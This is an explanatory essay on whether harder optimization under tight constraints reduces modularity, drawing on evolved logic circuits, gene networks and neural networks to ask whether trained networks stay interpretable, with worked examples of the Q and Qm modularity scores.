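# Does harder optimization under tight constraints make systems less modular and neural networks harder to interpret?

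## What modularity is and why interpretability depends on it

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network does its task well. Nobody writes the resulting procedure, and developers can train a very capable network without knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. The first step requires a network whose parts make sense separately. This property is usually called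 modularity, in machines and organisms as well as in neural networks. Researchers don't yet know whether strong optimization under tight limits destroys it.

Most machines are modular, with each part doing one main job. A motor turns something, a frame holds the machine up, and a capacitor is there only for its electrical properties. In principle, one part could do several jobs. A motor's copper coil could also serve as a heat pipe that cools a neighbouring component, its iron core could bear structural load, and with the right shape the coil could also broadcast a signal. Engineers hardly ever build motors like this. Separate parts may work better, or they may only be easier to design, cheaper to buy and simpler to replace. In the second case, machines are modular because of the designer's limits, and a more capable designer working under tighter constraints would abandon modularity.

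Some designers of precision sensors do give up separate parts. Working with very little room, a strict weight limit and almost no limit on price, they have made parts that were both structural and functional, with the subsystems running through one another. Even here, some jobs are better kept apart. A mirror that must stay extremely flat should carry neither heat nor mechanical stress, because both distort it, so a plain mirror next to a plain heat sink will probably beat any single object that does both jobs. Part of the case for separate parts is therefore physical and still applies under tight constraints, to an extent that depends on how badly one job interferes with another.

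Training a neural network doesn't involve choosing standard parts or repairing broken ones. If those are the main reasons systems have modules, there is no obvious reason for training to keep a network modular.

### Modules, sharing and reuse

A module is a group of components that interact strongly with each other and weakly with everything else, and that together do an identifiable job. For example, the battery pack of a cordless drill contains many connected cells and wires, has only a few contacts with the rest of the drill, and supplies its power. *Varieties of Modules* (Winther, 2001) reviews how biologists use the word and finds the same contrast between strong internal and weak external connections, though only as one criterion among several. Winther adds that a module may have no function, one, or many. Structure and function therefore need separate terms.

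Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections form separate clusters, regardless of what the clusters do. An office where people talk mostly to their own department is structurally modular, even if every department does a bit of everything. Functional modularity is the degree to which separate components carry out separate functions, as in a kitchen where a kettle boils the water and a toaster toasts the bread.

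Component sharing means that one component serves several different functions, so changing it for one disturbs the others. For example, a wall may divide two rooms, hold up the floor above and hide the water pipes. Anyone who removes it to enlarge the kitchen must also deal with the ceiling and the plumbing. Module reuse, which can look similar on a diagram, means that a whole module does the same job in several places, as when one boiler heats water for both the shower and the kitchen sink. Reuse also ties functions together, since both run cold if the boiler fails. But someone who understands what the boiler does for the shower also understands what it does for the sink, whereas knowing that the wall divides two rooms gives no hint of the pipes. A system that reuses modules can therefore still be understood part by part, unlike one that shares components.

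Living cells contain both reuse and component sharing. Winther's example of reuse is the microtubule, a hollow protein tube found in both a cell's internal skeleton and cilia, the fine hairs on the surface of some cells. An example of component sharing comes from *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007), which compares two related bacteria. *E. coli* has one pathway for the amino acid histidine and another for purines, which are building blocks of DNA. Both pathways convert a starting substance, PRPP, into an intermediate, AICAR. The duplication seems to be useful because *E. coli* sometimes lives where one product is plentiful and then needs only the pathway for the other. *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, always has to make histidine, so its purine pathway can rely on the histidine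 pathway for AICAR. Many genes in this merged pathway help make both products. *Buchnera* therefore needs fewer enzymes, but disabling one of these genes to stop one product would also affect the other.

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) tests neural networks for specialization and reuse. The researchers froze a trained network's weights, then learned a mask that kept the weights needed for one function and deleted as many others as possible. The remaining weights count as the module for that function. A network specializes if it uses different weights for very different functions, and it reuses weights if it uses the same ones each time it needs the same function. In one experiment, the networks had to add two pairs of numbers that arrived at separate inputs. They learned two adders, although one would have been enough. After the researchers deleted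 every weight that the first sum needed, a simple feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, and a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, did so essentially always.

Finding two adders in a network takes twice as long as finding one, but each can be understood on its own. A network with spare copies can also drop them under pressure before it has to make one component do two different jobs. A tighter limit might therefore first lead the network to reuse a single adder wherever it needs to add, which is harmless, and only later to share components between different jobs.

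The choice of component also matters. Csordás and colleagues look at weights because a neuron can simply relay signals, so two functions may use the same neuron but different weights. A network's functions can therefore overlap much more in their neurons than in their weights.

### Scoring structure: Q and Qm

Structural modularity has a standard score. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed taking the fraction of links that fall inside modules and subtracting the fraction that would fall there by chance. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

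$$Q=\sum_{s=1}^{m}\bigl[\,l_s/L-(d_s/2L)^2\,\bigr]$$

Here *m* is the number of modules in the proposed split, *L* is the number of links in the whole network, and *l_s* is the number of links with both ends inside module *s*. The total degree of module *s*, *d_s*, is the sum of the number of links at each of its nodes. Every link has two ends, so the network has 2*L* ends, and *d_s*/2*L* is the share of them in module *s*. If the ends paired up at random, the chance of both ends of a link being in *s* would be that share squared.

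Suppose a network has six nodes that form two triangles, joined by a single bridge, for seven links in total. Each triangle has three internal links. Two of its nodes have two links each and the third, where the bridge attaches, has three, so the triangle's total degree is 7. Each triangle then contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 3/7 − 1/4 = 5/28, and together they give Q = 5/14, or about 0.36. A second bridge lowers the score to 0.25, and a third lowers it to about 0.17. With all nine possible bridges, the same split scores −0.1, which is worse than chance. Treating the whole network as one module always gives zero.

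Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong community structure typically have a Q between about 0.3 and 0.7. That range is a poor guide to any single network. The modules usually aren't known in advance, so an algorithm searches for the split with the highest Q. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* points out that even a random network can then score high, because the search keeps the best split it finds, and locally dense patches turn up most easily in sparse networks. The highest possible Q also depends on the number of modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that *m* equal modules with no links between them score 1 − 1/*m*, which is 0.5 for two modules and 0.75 for four.

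Qm corrects for both. Parter and colleagues compute it as

$$Q_m=\frac{Q_{real}-Q_{rand}}{Q_{max}-Q_{rand}}$$

where *Q_real* is the score of the network under study, *Q_rand* is the average score of randomized networks whose nodes keep the same numbers of links, and *Q_max* is the ceiling. A network no more modular than its randomized versions gets 0, and a maximally modular one gets 1. Suppose that randomized versions of the two triangles averaged 0.2. With a ceiling of 0.5, Qm would be about 0.52. If they averaged 0.3, the same network would get only 0.29. The raw score is 0.36 in both cases.

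Modularity scores have other problems that normalizing does not fix. Fortunato and Barthélemy built a ring of 30 clusters, each with five nodes all linked to one another, and a single link between neighbouring clusters. Treating each cluster as a module scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring clusters in pairs scores 0.888, so an algorithm that maximizes Q merges clusters that should be separate. In a network with *L* links, the method can miss even cleanly separated modules if they have fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal links. With a billion links, that threshold is over 22,000. Applying the method to a neural network also requires choosing how to turn its weights into links, and two sizeable weights can cancel each other's effect while still counting as links.

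Q's larger limitation is that it measures only connections. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether structural modules also specialize in function. They built networks from two groups of 25 neurons, with dense links inside each group and an adjustable fraction *p* of the possible links between the groups. Each group saw one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. One simple solution is for each group to recognize its own digit and send the other group a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

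For this layout, Q equals (1 − *p*)/(2(1 + *p*)), which is at most 0.5. Even when Q was above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the cross-links remain, the groups specialized only weakly. Béna and Goodman tested this by training a separate reader to extract each digit from each group's activity, by disabling one group and measuring the damage, and by correlating activity with the digits. All three measures rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. A high Q is therefore weak evidence that a network's clusters perform separate functions, yet some of the evidence about evolved and trained networks is little more than a high Q.

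### When a part can be studied alone

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic account of why modules make a system easier to understand. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at the same temperature.

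In a table of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles from the same room listed together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and everything else is zero or small. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the long-run changes. If the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions, the blocks would disappear. An observer could still group the cubicles, but a description of one group would become inaccurate as soon as its neighbours changed.

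The condition behind Simon's results applies to neural networks, although the results themselves do not carry over as theorems because a network does not settle towards a common temperature. A researcher can describe one part alone if the rest of the network affects it little, or affects it through something that a short summary captures, like the single bit in Béna and Goodman's task. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal. Where outside influence is strong and varied, an account of one part that fits the inputs under study can fail on other inputs.

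Researchers started with the parts that the architecture supplies, but these turned out to be poor units. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, are polysemantic too, and they consider whole layers too coarse to be natural units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that individual parameters also often fail to match a function, and calls the question of how to divide a network a core open problem.

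Researchers therefore work with features and circuits, which can't be identified from the architecture alone. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". It usually corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. One hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting these patterns overlap. If so, each neuron in a trained network normally helps represent several features, and the practical question is whether features and circuits are any more separate from one another than neurons are.

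### What "harder optimization" can mean

People who say that harder optimization destroys modules may have any of three changes in mind, and these need not have the same effect.

Longer search, through more training steps or more generations of simulated evolution, gives the process more chances to find unusual solutions. Simon's example of a safe shows why this might matter. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so trying combinations blindly takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can solve one dial at a time, and the average falls to five hundred. Sharing components is like removing the clicks, because changing one part changes the right setting for the others. On this view, modular designs are common because weak search can reach them, and a stronger search could reach tangled designs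 that perform better. It is unclear how far this applies to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together, with a signal for each about which way to move, and so doesn't depend on solving one part at a time.

Strengthening the penalty on resource use is different from lengthening the search. The process maximizes performance minus λ times resource use, and λ can increase without any change in the length of the search. The outcome depends on which resources the penalty covers.

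The remaining sense is less spare capacity, meaning fewer components for the same number of functions. Spare capacity depends on the ratio of neurons to functions, so model size alone does not determine it. A larger network has more neurons, but it also learns more functions.

A constraint can limit a system's parts or the connections between them. These two limits can favour different designs, so a claim about "tight constraints" doesn't predict much unless it specifies which resource is limited. Suppose a network computes two functions, each from its own three inputs. In a separate design, each function has two middle neurons of its own. This takes four middle neurons and 16 links, with twelve links from the inputs to the middle neurons and four from there to the outputs. Suppose also that a shared design needs only three middle neurons, each connected to all six inputs and both outputs.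 It saves one neuron but needs 24 links. A cap of three middle neurons forces the shared design, while a penalty on links alone favours the separate one. If both neurons and links are penalized, the shared design is better only when the penalty per neuron is more than eight times the penalty per link. The numbers are arbitrary, and in other cases sharing could save links too, such as when two functions need the same intermediate result.

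These distinctions make the hypothesis testable. For a fixed set of different tasks and a fixed standard of performance, the number of different functions that depend on each component should rise as the number of available components shrinks. At a fixed size, it should rise further with longer training. A direct test is to disable components one at a time and count how many functions suffer, excluding cases where the component does the same job for each function. The hypothesis fails if smaller networks separate functions more cleanly across components, or if they save space only by dropping duplicates and reusing modules. The prediction does not extend to a rising penalty on connections, which may well reduce sharing.

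The claim about interpretability adds that more sharing should make an equally accurate explanation harder to obtain. Sharing could rise without having this effect if some method could recover the separate functions from shared components with little extra work.

Béna and Goodman's experiments contradict the simple version of the hypothesis, which predicts that having fewer neurons reduces specialization. They varied both the number of links between their two groups and the number of neurons in each, and specialization grew as either became very scarce. When both groups saw both digits, specialization depended on group size. It appeared at about the point where one group became too small to recognize two digits, so the groups had to divide the work. The test is narrow, with small networks, two digits and a boundary between the groups that the experimenters drew themselves. It also measures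 the specialization of whole groups, and doesn't show whether the neurons inside a group took on more jobs each. Still, it rules out any general law that fewer parts mean less specialization.

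## Evolved circuits: fixed goals remove modules and changing goals keep them

Simulated evolution lets researchers watch modules form and disappear. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random designs and scores each one on a task. It copies the best scorers with small random changes, or mutations, and repeats this for thousands of generations. The resulting designs are usually non-modular. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) point out in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that this is a familiar problem with evolved hardware, software and neural networks, and that even a population that starts from a modular solution soon moves to non-modular ones. Natural evolution also works by mutation and selection, yet it produces animals with modular bodies, in which organs such as the lungs and stomach are separate.

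In Kashtan and Alon's simulations (*Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, 2005), modules disappeared when the goal stayed the same and survived when it kept changing in a particular way.

### Circuits under fixed and changing goals

Kashtan and Alon built their circuits from NAND gates, which take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 0 only if both are 1. Enough of these gates can compute any logical function. Mutations rewired the circuits, and selection favoured those that gave more correct answers. To limit circuit size, Kashtan and Alon also reduced a circuit's fitness for each gate above a set number.

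The fixed goal was (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the circuit had to output true only when X differed from Y and Z differed from W. An engineer would build one XOR for each pair and combine their outputs with an AND. Evolution produced perfect circuits in 36 of 50 runs, but they didn't have this structure. Their modularity score, Qm, was 0.12, only slightly above the 0 of a randomized network.

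In another set of runs, Kashtan and Alon switched the last step of the goal between AND and OR every 20 generations. Both versions need the same two XORs. These are modularly varying goals, meaning goals that change over time but always combine the same subgoals. All 50 runs now succeeded, and Qm rose to 0.54.

Changing the goal sped evolution up. In a follow-up, *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), the same group found larger speedups for harder problems. In the logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution needed under a fixed goal, so a problem that took 100 times as long as another would have a speedup about 25 times as large.

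Qm measures only wiring, but these circuits are small enough to inspect directly. In the typical examples Kashtan and colleagues show, the circuit evolved under a fixed goal has ten gates and no recognizable parts. The circuit evolved under changing goals has eleven gates in three modules. Two modules compute XOR, and the third computes AND or OR depending on the current goal. In this case, the structural modules had separate functions.

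Kashtan and Alon saw a weaker effect in small neural networks. The input was a simple retina of four by two pixels, each black or white. Certain patterns in each half counted as objects. The network had to determine whether there was an object on both sides or, in the other version of the goal, on at least one side. Qm was 0.15 under a fixed goal and 0.35 when the goal alternated.

### What happens when the goal stops changing

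Kashtan and Alon also started with modular circuits and evolved them under a fixed goal, with a fitness penalty of 0.2 for each gate above ten. The circuits lost their modularity within tens of generations, a period in which a changing goal would have switched only a few times.

This experiment bears directly on the hypothesis that strong optimization under tight limits destroys modules, because it starts with working modules and keeps optimizing them with a limited number of parts. Counting gates shows how tight the limit was. An XOR takes four NAND gates. The first receives X and Y, the second receives X and the first gate's output, the third receives Y and the first gate's output, and the fourth combines the second and third. An AND takes two gates, a NAND and a second NAND that inverts its output. An OR takes three, two to invert the inputs and one to combine the results. The plain modular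 design therefore needs 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 gates for the AND goal and 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 for the OR goal.

With OR as the fixed goal, the plain modular design is one gate over the limit. If a perfect circuit scores 1, this design scores 0.8. If the score is the share of the 16 possible inputs for which a circuit gives the correct output, a ten-gate circuit with three wrong outputs scores higher, at 0.81. Selection would strongly favour any change that saved a gate, such as making one gate serve both halves of the problem, which is how tight limits are supposed to produce component sharing.

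This explanation fits the AND goal less well. The plain modular design for AND has exactly ten gates, which incurs no penalty, and the penalty gives no reward for using fewer. A modular circuit that has eleven gates because it evolved under alternating AND and OR goals could drop the spare gate and stay modular. Yet evolution under a fixed AND goal produces tangled circuits, and the typical one that Kashtan and colleagues show also has ten gates.

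Something besides the shortage of gates must therefore reduce modularity. Kashtan and colleagues argue that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually score better. There are so many ways to add a link between two modules that at least one of them almost always raises fitness. Even when modular and non-modular designs score the same, mutations will move a population toward the non-modular ones because there are more of them.

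The retina task provides some evidence for this. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks for the version with objects on both sides, selecting them on performance alone. After 25,000 generations, the networks had a median Q of 0.18, and the left and right inputs did not fall into different clusters in any of the 50 runs. Using another search method, Clune and colleagues found networks that performed perfectly at both high and low modularity, so selecting on performance alone did not favor modular networks.

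Raising the gate limit could distinguish the two explanations. If a shortage of parts destroyed the modules, they should survive an OR goal once the limit rises from ten gates to eleven or more. If the number of tangled solutions destroyed them, they should disappear even with fifteen gates, and perhaps faster, because spare gates allow more ways to connect the modules. In neural networks, extra capacity would protect modules under the first explanation but not under the second. The decay experiment shows that modules can disappear quickly under a fixed goal, but it used only one gate limit, so it can't separate the two causes.

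### Why changing goals protect modules

Kashtan and colleagues designed their 2009 model to be simple enough to solve exactly. A system receives a list of numbers **v** and multiplies it by a matrix **A** to produce its output. The goal specifies which output **u** a given input should produce. Apart from a constant, the fitness is

$$F(A)=-\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^{2}-\lVert Av-u\rVert^{2}$$

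The first term penalizes strong links, and the second is the squared error. ε is small because correct output matters more than keeping links weak. With two inputs and two outputs, the system is modular when each output depends only on its own input, which means *a*₁₂ and *a*₂₁ are zero.

Suppose the input (1, 1) should produce the output (1, 1). The first output is *a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂, so any two numbers that add up to 1 give the right answer. The modular choice is 1 and 0, whose squares add up to 1, while the squares of ½ and ½ add up to only ½. The same is true of the second output, so the total penalty is 2ε for the modular system and about ε for the mixed one. Under this fixed goal, the best system uses both inputs in each output.

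The squared penalty causes this result because it is lower for two weak links than for one strong link. A penalty on the number of links would favour the modular system, which has two links instead of four. The model also does not limit the number of parts, so it shows that a fixed goal can remove modules even when parts are not scarce.

A second goal is that the input (1, −1) should produce (1, −1). For the first output, this requires *a*₁₁ − *a*₁₂ = 1. The solution with the smallest entries for this goal alone is ½ and −½, which is also mixed. Only *a*₁₁ = 1 and *a*₁₂ = 0 satisfy both goals. On a graph of *a*₁₁ against *a*₁₂, the solutions to each goal form a line, and the two lines cross at the modular solution. Each time the goal switches, the system moves towards the other line, and these movements bring it to the crossing point.

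If the goals switch very quickly, the system in effect optimizes their average. The average squared error of the first output is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(a_{11}+a_{12}-1)^{2}+(a_{11}-a_{12}-1)^{2}\bigr]=(a_{11}-1)^{2}+a_{12}^{2}$$

Under a single goal, a change in *a*₁₁ could compensate for an unwanted cross-link *a*₁₂. On average across the goals, no value of *a*₁₁ can compensate for it, so any cross-link increases the error.

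The model also explains the speedup. Under one goal, the system quickly reaches the line of correct solutions, but then only the small cost term moves it along the line, so reaching the optimum takes time proportional to 1/ε. With both goals, every direction away from the modular solution increases the error, so the system reaches that solution quickly however small ε is.

When the goals stop changing, the penalty again makes the system less modular. Kashtan and colleagues started a three-input version of the model from a modular matrix and held the goal fixed, repeating this for 20 different goals. Modularity declined over a time of about 1/ε, so a stronger penalty removes modules sooner, but in the model they disappear under any fixed goal if the optimization runs for long enough. They also proved that the best system for a single goal scores higher on it than the modular system does. In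 one three-input example, the penalty was 3.7ε for the best system and 5ε for the modular one. Kashtan's doctoral thesis similarly describes the simulated circuits and networks as highly optimal and non-modular under constant goals, and the modular designs as sub-optimal but quick to adapt.

Random changes of goal do not have the same effect. In three dimensions, the lines of solutions for two unrelated goals almost never meet, so the goals generally have no solution in common. A system that switches between them ends up moving around the place where the lines come closest, and performs poorly on both goals. In the rare cases where unrelated goals share a non-modular solution, the system quickly becomes non-modular too. Switching goals moves a system towards a solution the goals share, so it produces modules only if that solution is modular.

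In this model, the same matrix can satisfy both goals, but no logic circuit can compute both AND and OR without some rewiring. Kashtan and colleagues therefore also tested goals with slightly different modular solutions. The system became modular and then moved back and forth between the two solutions. The goals had to switch slowly enough for the system to adapt each time, but fast enough that it didn't drift towards the non-modular optimum between switches.

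In biology, the theory predicts modules where requirements vary independently and tangled parts where they stay constant. *Evolution of Modularity*, a summary of a chapter in Alon's textbook on biological circuits, gives examples of both. Bacteria differ in which chemicals they pursue and avoid, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. An animal's food can change without changing how it needs to breathe, and animals have separate digestive tracts and lungs. The ribosome, which builds proteins in every cell, has much the same job everywhere, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. These examples fit the theory, but they are a handful of illustrations, and it is hard to say in advance which requirements vary independently. Clune and colleagues note that nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they change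 often enough.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to reproduce the retina experiment. Its networks didn't become modular under either fixed or changing goals, even when the team tried different mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies. The team called this result tentative because it had used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon for choosing which networks reproduce, and had not tried the logic circuits. But it also argued that such details shouldn't matter if the effect is as general as the original paper suggests.

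The team suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals selects for networks that suit that particular switch. A tangled network might happen to need even fewer changes than a modular one to turn AND into OR, and repeated switching would then favour it. Modules would be most useful for changes that are new to the system. The team therefore proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set with the same subgoals, and never repeating one. It also considered a simpler explanation, that its search could not find the modular solutions.

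The team planned a more exact replication. Its work appears in a five-post series, *Selection Theorems*, but no post's title mentions a replication.

Nine years earlier, Clune and colleagues had found that alternating goals did increase modularity on the same task. They used a different genetic algorithm, with mutations that closely followed Kashtan and Alon's. The effect was strong only when the goals changed quickly. The AI Safety Camp result therefore suggests that the effect depends on details of the search, but doesn't show that the original finding was an accident. Experiments with other evolved networks also support this dependence on the search.

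### How the search itself affects modules

Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, evolved modules under a fixed goal without penalizing connections. Most simulations mutate a link's strength by adding a random number to it. Friedlander and colleagues instead multiplied the strength by a random number, which they consider more realistic for biology because the effects of several mutations on how strongly molecules bind tend to multiply.

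In their simplest example, two numbers must add up to 1. With additive mutations, the population spreads out along the line of correct solutions. With multiplicative mutations, it gathers near the two ends, where one number is almost 0 and the other almost 1. Multiplying a number close to zero changes it very little, so a weak link usually stays weak.

The same thing happened in a two-layer system, described by matrices **A** and **B**, whose product had to equal a target matrix. When the target was modular, multiplicative mutations led to two modular layers, while additive mutations led to two non-modular layers that still gave the right output. If the target passes each input to its own output, any invertible **A** works, even a non-modular one, because **B** can be its inverse. A modular task can therefore have infinitely many non-modular solutions, and the type of mutation determines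 which kind evolution reaches. Selection also had to be fairly lenient, or the population could not escape from non-modular solutions.

Stricter selection also reduced modularity in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* (Qin, Gedeon and McKay, 2018), which modeled networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off. Each network had to restore a target pattern of gene activity after random disturbances, and after 500 generations it had to restore a second pattern as well. Half of the genes had the same state in both patterns and the other half had opposite states, so the natural design had two modules. Modularity (Q) ended at 0.34 when the best networks had no special protection, and at 0.27 when the ten best in each generation survived automatically. It ended at 0.37 when each parent was the best of two random candidates, and at 0.28 when each was the best of ten.

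This doesn't show that harder optimization destroys modules, because the stricter methods also produced slightly less fit networks. They were greedier, but not better at optimization. Qin and colleagues then took 40 networks that were among the fittest but not very modular, and deleted every link between the two modules. Fitness increased in 24 of them, often through a series of deletions that each helped, and the improved networks were fitter than any the search had found. A better search would have removed the links between modules in those 24 networks.

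Among the networks that evolution itself produced, the fittest were generally not the most modular. The best of the most modular networks had an average fitness of 0.948, against 0.950 for the fittest. In a larger version with 15 genes and seven patterns, the gap was wider, at 0.910 against 0.942. Still, the deletions show that a design with many cross-links is not necessarily efficient, so a researcher who finds cross-links in a trained network can't assume that they do anything useful.

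Qin and colleagues also compared random disturbances that changed every generation with a set that stayed the same throughout a run. The changing disturbances led to higher fitness and a Q of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the fixed set, but the difference in Q was not significant at the 1% level. They suggest that the changes helped the search leave flat regions where many networks scored equally well.

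Network size may also matter, though not enough to produce modules by itself. Earlier work had found that modular networks are less efficient than others when small but slightly more efficient when large. Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, simulated networks whose connections could evolve and found that this advantage did not make modularity evolve.

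### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

In all these simulations, components affect one another only through their links, but in physical hardware they can also interact in other ways. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), by Adrian Thompson, describes a circuit evolved on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a user can change. Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, selecting circuits that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuits had no clock, the regular signal that normally keeps digital components in step. The cells respond within nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, so a human designer would have found it hard to measure the difference with so few cells.

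After a few thousand generations the circuit worked almost perfectly, and it needed only a minority of the hundred cells. Some of the needed cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They presumably influenced the other cells through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. If it was the power supply, then the same component both powered the cells and carried signals between them, and a wiring diagram would not show this sharing. The circuit also performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, although further evolution soon repaired it.

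Thompson's goal and test conditions were both fixed. He tested every candidate on the same small area of the same chip, so a circuit could safely depend on the quirks of that area. Changing the chip or the location during evolution would have penalized this dependence, much as switching goals penalizes cross-links. Neural networks are easier to study in one respect, since their weights and activations record every interaction between their neurons, though those interactions may be tangled.

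### Which kind of goal neural network training resembles

Training a neural network resembles evolution under a fixed goal in several ways. Developers usually choose one measure of error and minimize it over very many steps. Many also add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that has the same squared form as the penalty in the 2009 model. In that model, modules disappear given a fixed goal, a squared penalty and enough time.

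Although the training data vary constantly, training comes close to optimizing a single average goal. Each step uses a different batch of examples, and a language model may have to translate one text, summarize another and continue a third. These tasks resemble modularly varying goals because they share subtasks, such as working out the grammar of a sentence. But each step changes the weights only slightly, so the differences between batches average out over many steps.

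An average goal can still favour modules. In the 2009 model, the two inputs were always equal under the first goal, so the system could use either input for either output. When the inputs had opposite signs, mixing them worsened performance, whether those inputs came later or were part of the same average. Varied data could separate functions in a neural network in the same way, if the data include enough cases where one factor changes while the other stays the same.

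This argument is weaker for networks with more than one layer, because varied data restrict a network's outputs much more than its internal structure. In Friedlander and colleagues' two-layer example, one layer can undo the mixing done by another, so the correct outputs can leave the internal structure almost entirely undetermined. The logic circuits also remained non-modular under a fixed goal, even though their task defined the correct output for all 16 inputs.

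Changing goals also kept the circuits modular by forcing them to rewire every 20 generations. A language model does not face this pressure during most of its training, because its input text usually indicates which task to do. It can learn both AND and OR and choose between them without changing its weights. Pressure for easy rewiring arises when developers change the training goal, for example by training a model first to predict text and then to follow instructions. This happens only a few times in a model's development, and Clune and colleagues found that slow changes had little effect.

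The comparison between evolution and training has limits. Gradient descent, the usual training method, only loosely resembles Friedlander and colleagues' additive mutations. It adds a small correction to each weight, but the size of the correction also depends on the weights in other layers. Modern networks are also far larger than any of these evolved systems.

One small, informal experiment tested changing goals with modern training methods. A network was given images of two handwritten digits side by side and had to output their sum. In another version, it had to output a weighted sum, and the weights changed during training without appearing in the input, so the network had to adapt each time. This version switched to the plain sum for the last ten of 100 passes through the data. The experimenter then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's activations changed, relative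 to their size. A smaller change meant that the network handled the two digits more separately. The average was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the changing one, over about four runs of each. Changing goals apparently made the network process the two digits somewhat more separately, but still far from independently.

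## Costs on connections: why some constraints produce modules

Modules can also evolve under a goal that never changes, if connections between components have a cost. Connections in an animal's brain have one because nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Clune and colleagues tested whether such a cost is enough to make networks modular.

### The retina task with a cost on wiring

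Clune and colleagues repeated their 50 retina runs with the same fixed goal of finding an object on both sides, but selected for low connection cost as well as performance. Performance was the share of the 256 possible images that a network classified correctly. Connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections, regardless of their strength. The inputs and output had fixed positions, and the neurons between them were placed to minimize this total. Performance mattered more, because selection considered connection cost only a quarter of the time. Networks in both sets of runs could have at most 14 neurons between their inputs and output, so the runs differed in whether selection considered connection cost, not in how many neurons were available.

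| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different clusters | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one neuron that solves the left side and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median performance | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

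A Q of 0.42 is weak evidence by itself that a network splits the task, since Béna and Goodman's groups barely specialized at that level. The neurons' outputs are better evidence. In 39% of the runs with a connection cost, one neuron gave the right answer for the left side on every image, and another did the same for the right side. No network that evolved for performance alone had such a pair. The cost therefore led some networks to split the task, although most runs didn't produce a split this clean.

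Clune and colleagues measured adaptation by taking 50 perfect networks of each kind and changing the goal. If a split network has one neuron that carries the result for the left side and another that carries the result for the right, the neuron that combines them can change from AND to OR with a small shift in its threshold, the level its input has to reach. A tangled network may have no single place to make the change. But the connection cost still applied after the goal changed, so the difference in adaptation speed may not come from structure alone.

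### The cheapest perfect networks

Clune and colleagues found perfect networks with both high and low modularity by using a search that rewarded networks for performing well and for differing in connection cost and modularity from those already found. The search kept the best network at each combination of cost and modularity. Below a cost of about 125 (in units of the squared distance between neighbouring pixels), perfect networks with lower costs tended to be more modular, and those with the lowest costs were highly modular.

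Connecting the two halves of the network takes extra links, which are usually long. In their press materials, Clune and colleagues compare links to roads, which are expensive to build. A city has many local roads but only a few highways to other cities.

The search also succeeded more often with the connection cost. To collect 50 perfect networks for the "both sides" goal, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs with the cost and 320 without it. For the "either side" goal, they needed 116 with it and 364 without it. They suggest this is because networks evolved under the cost had fewer neurons and connections to adjust.

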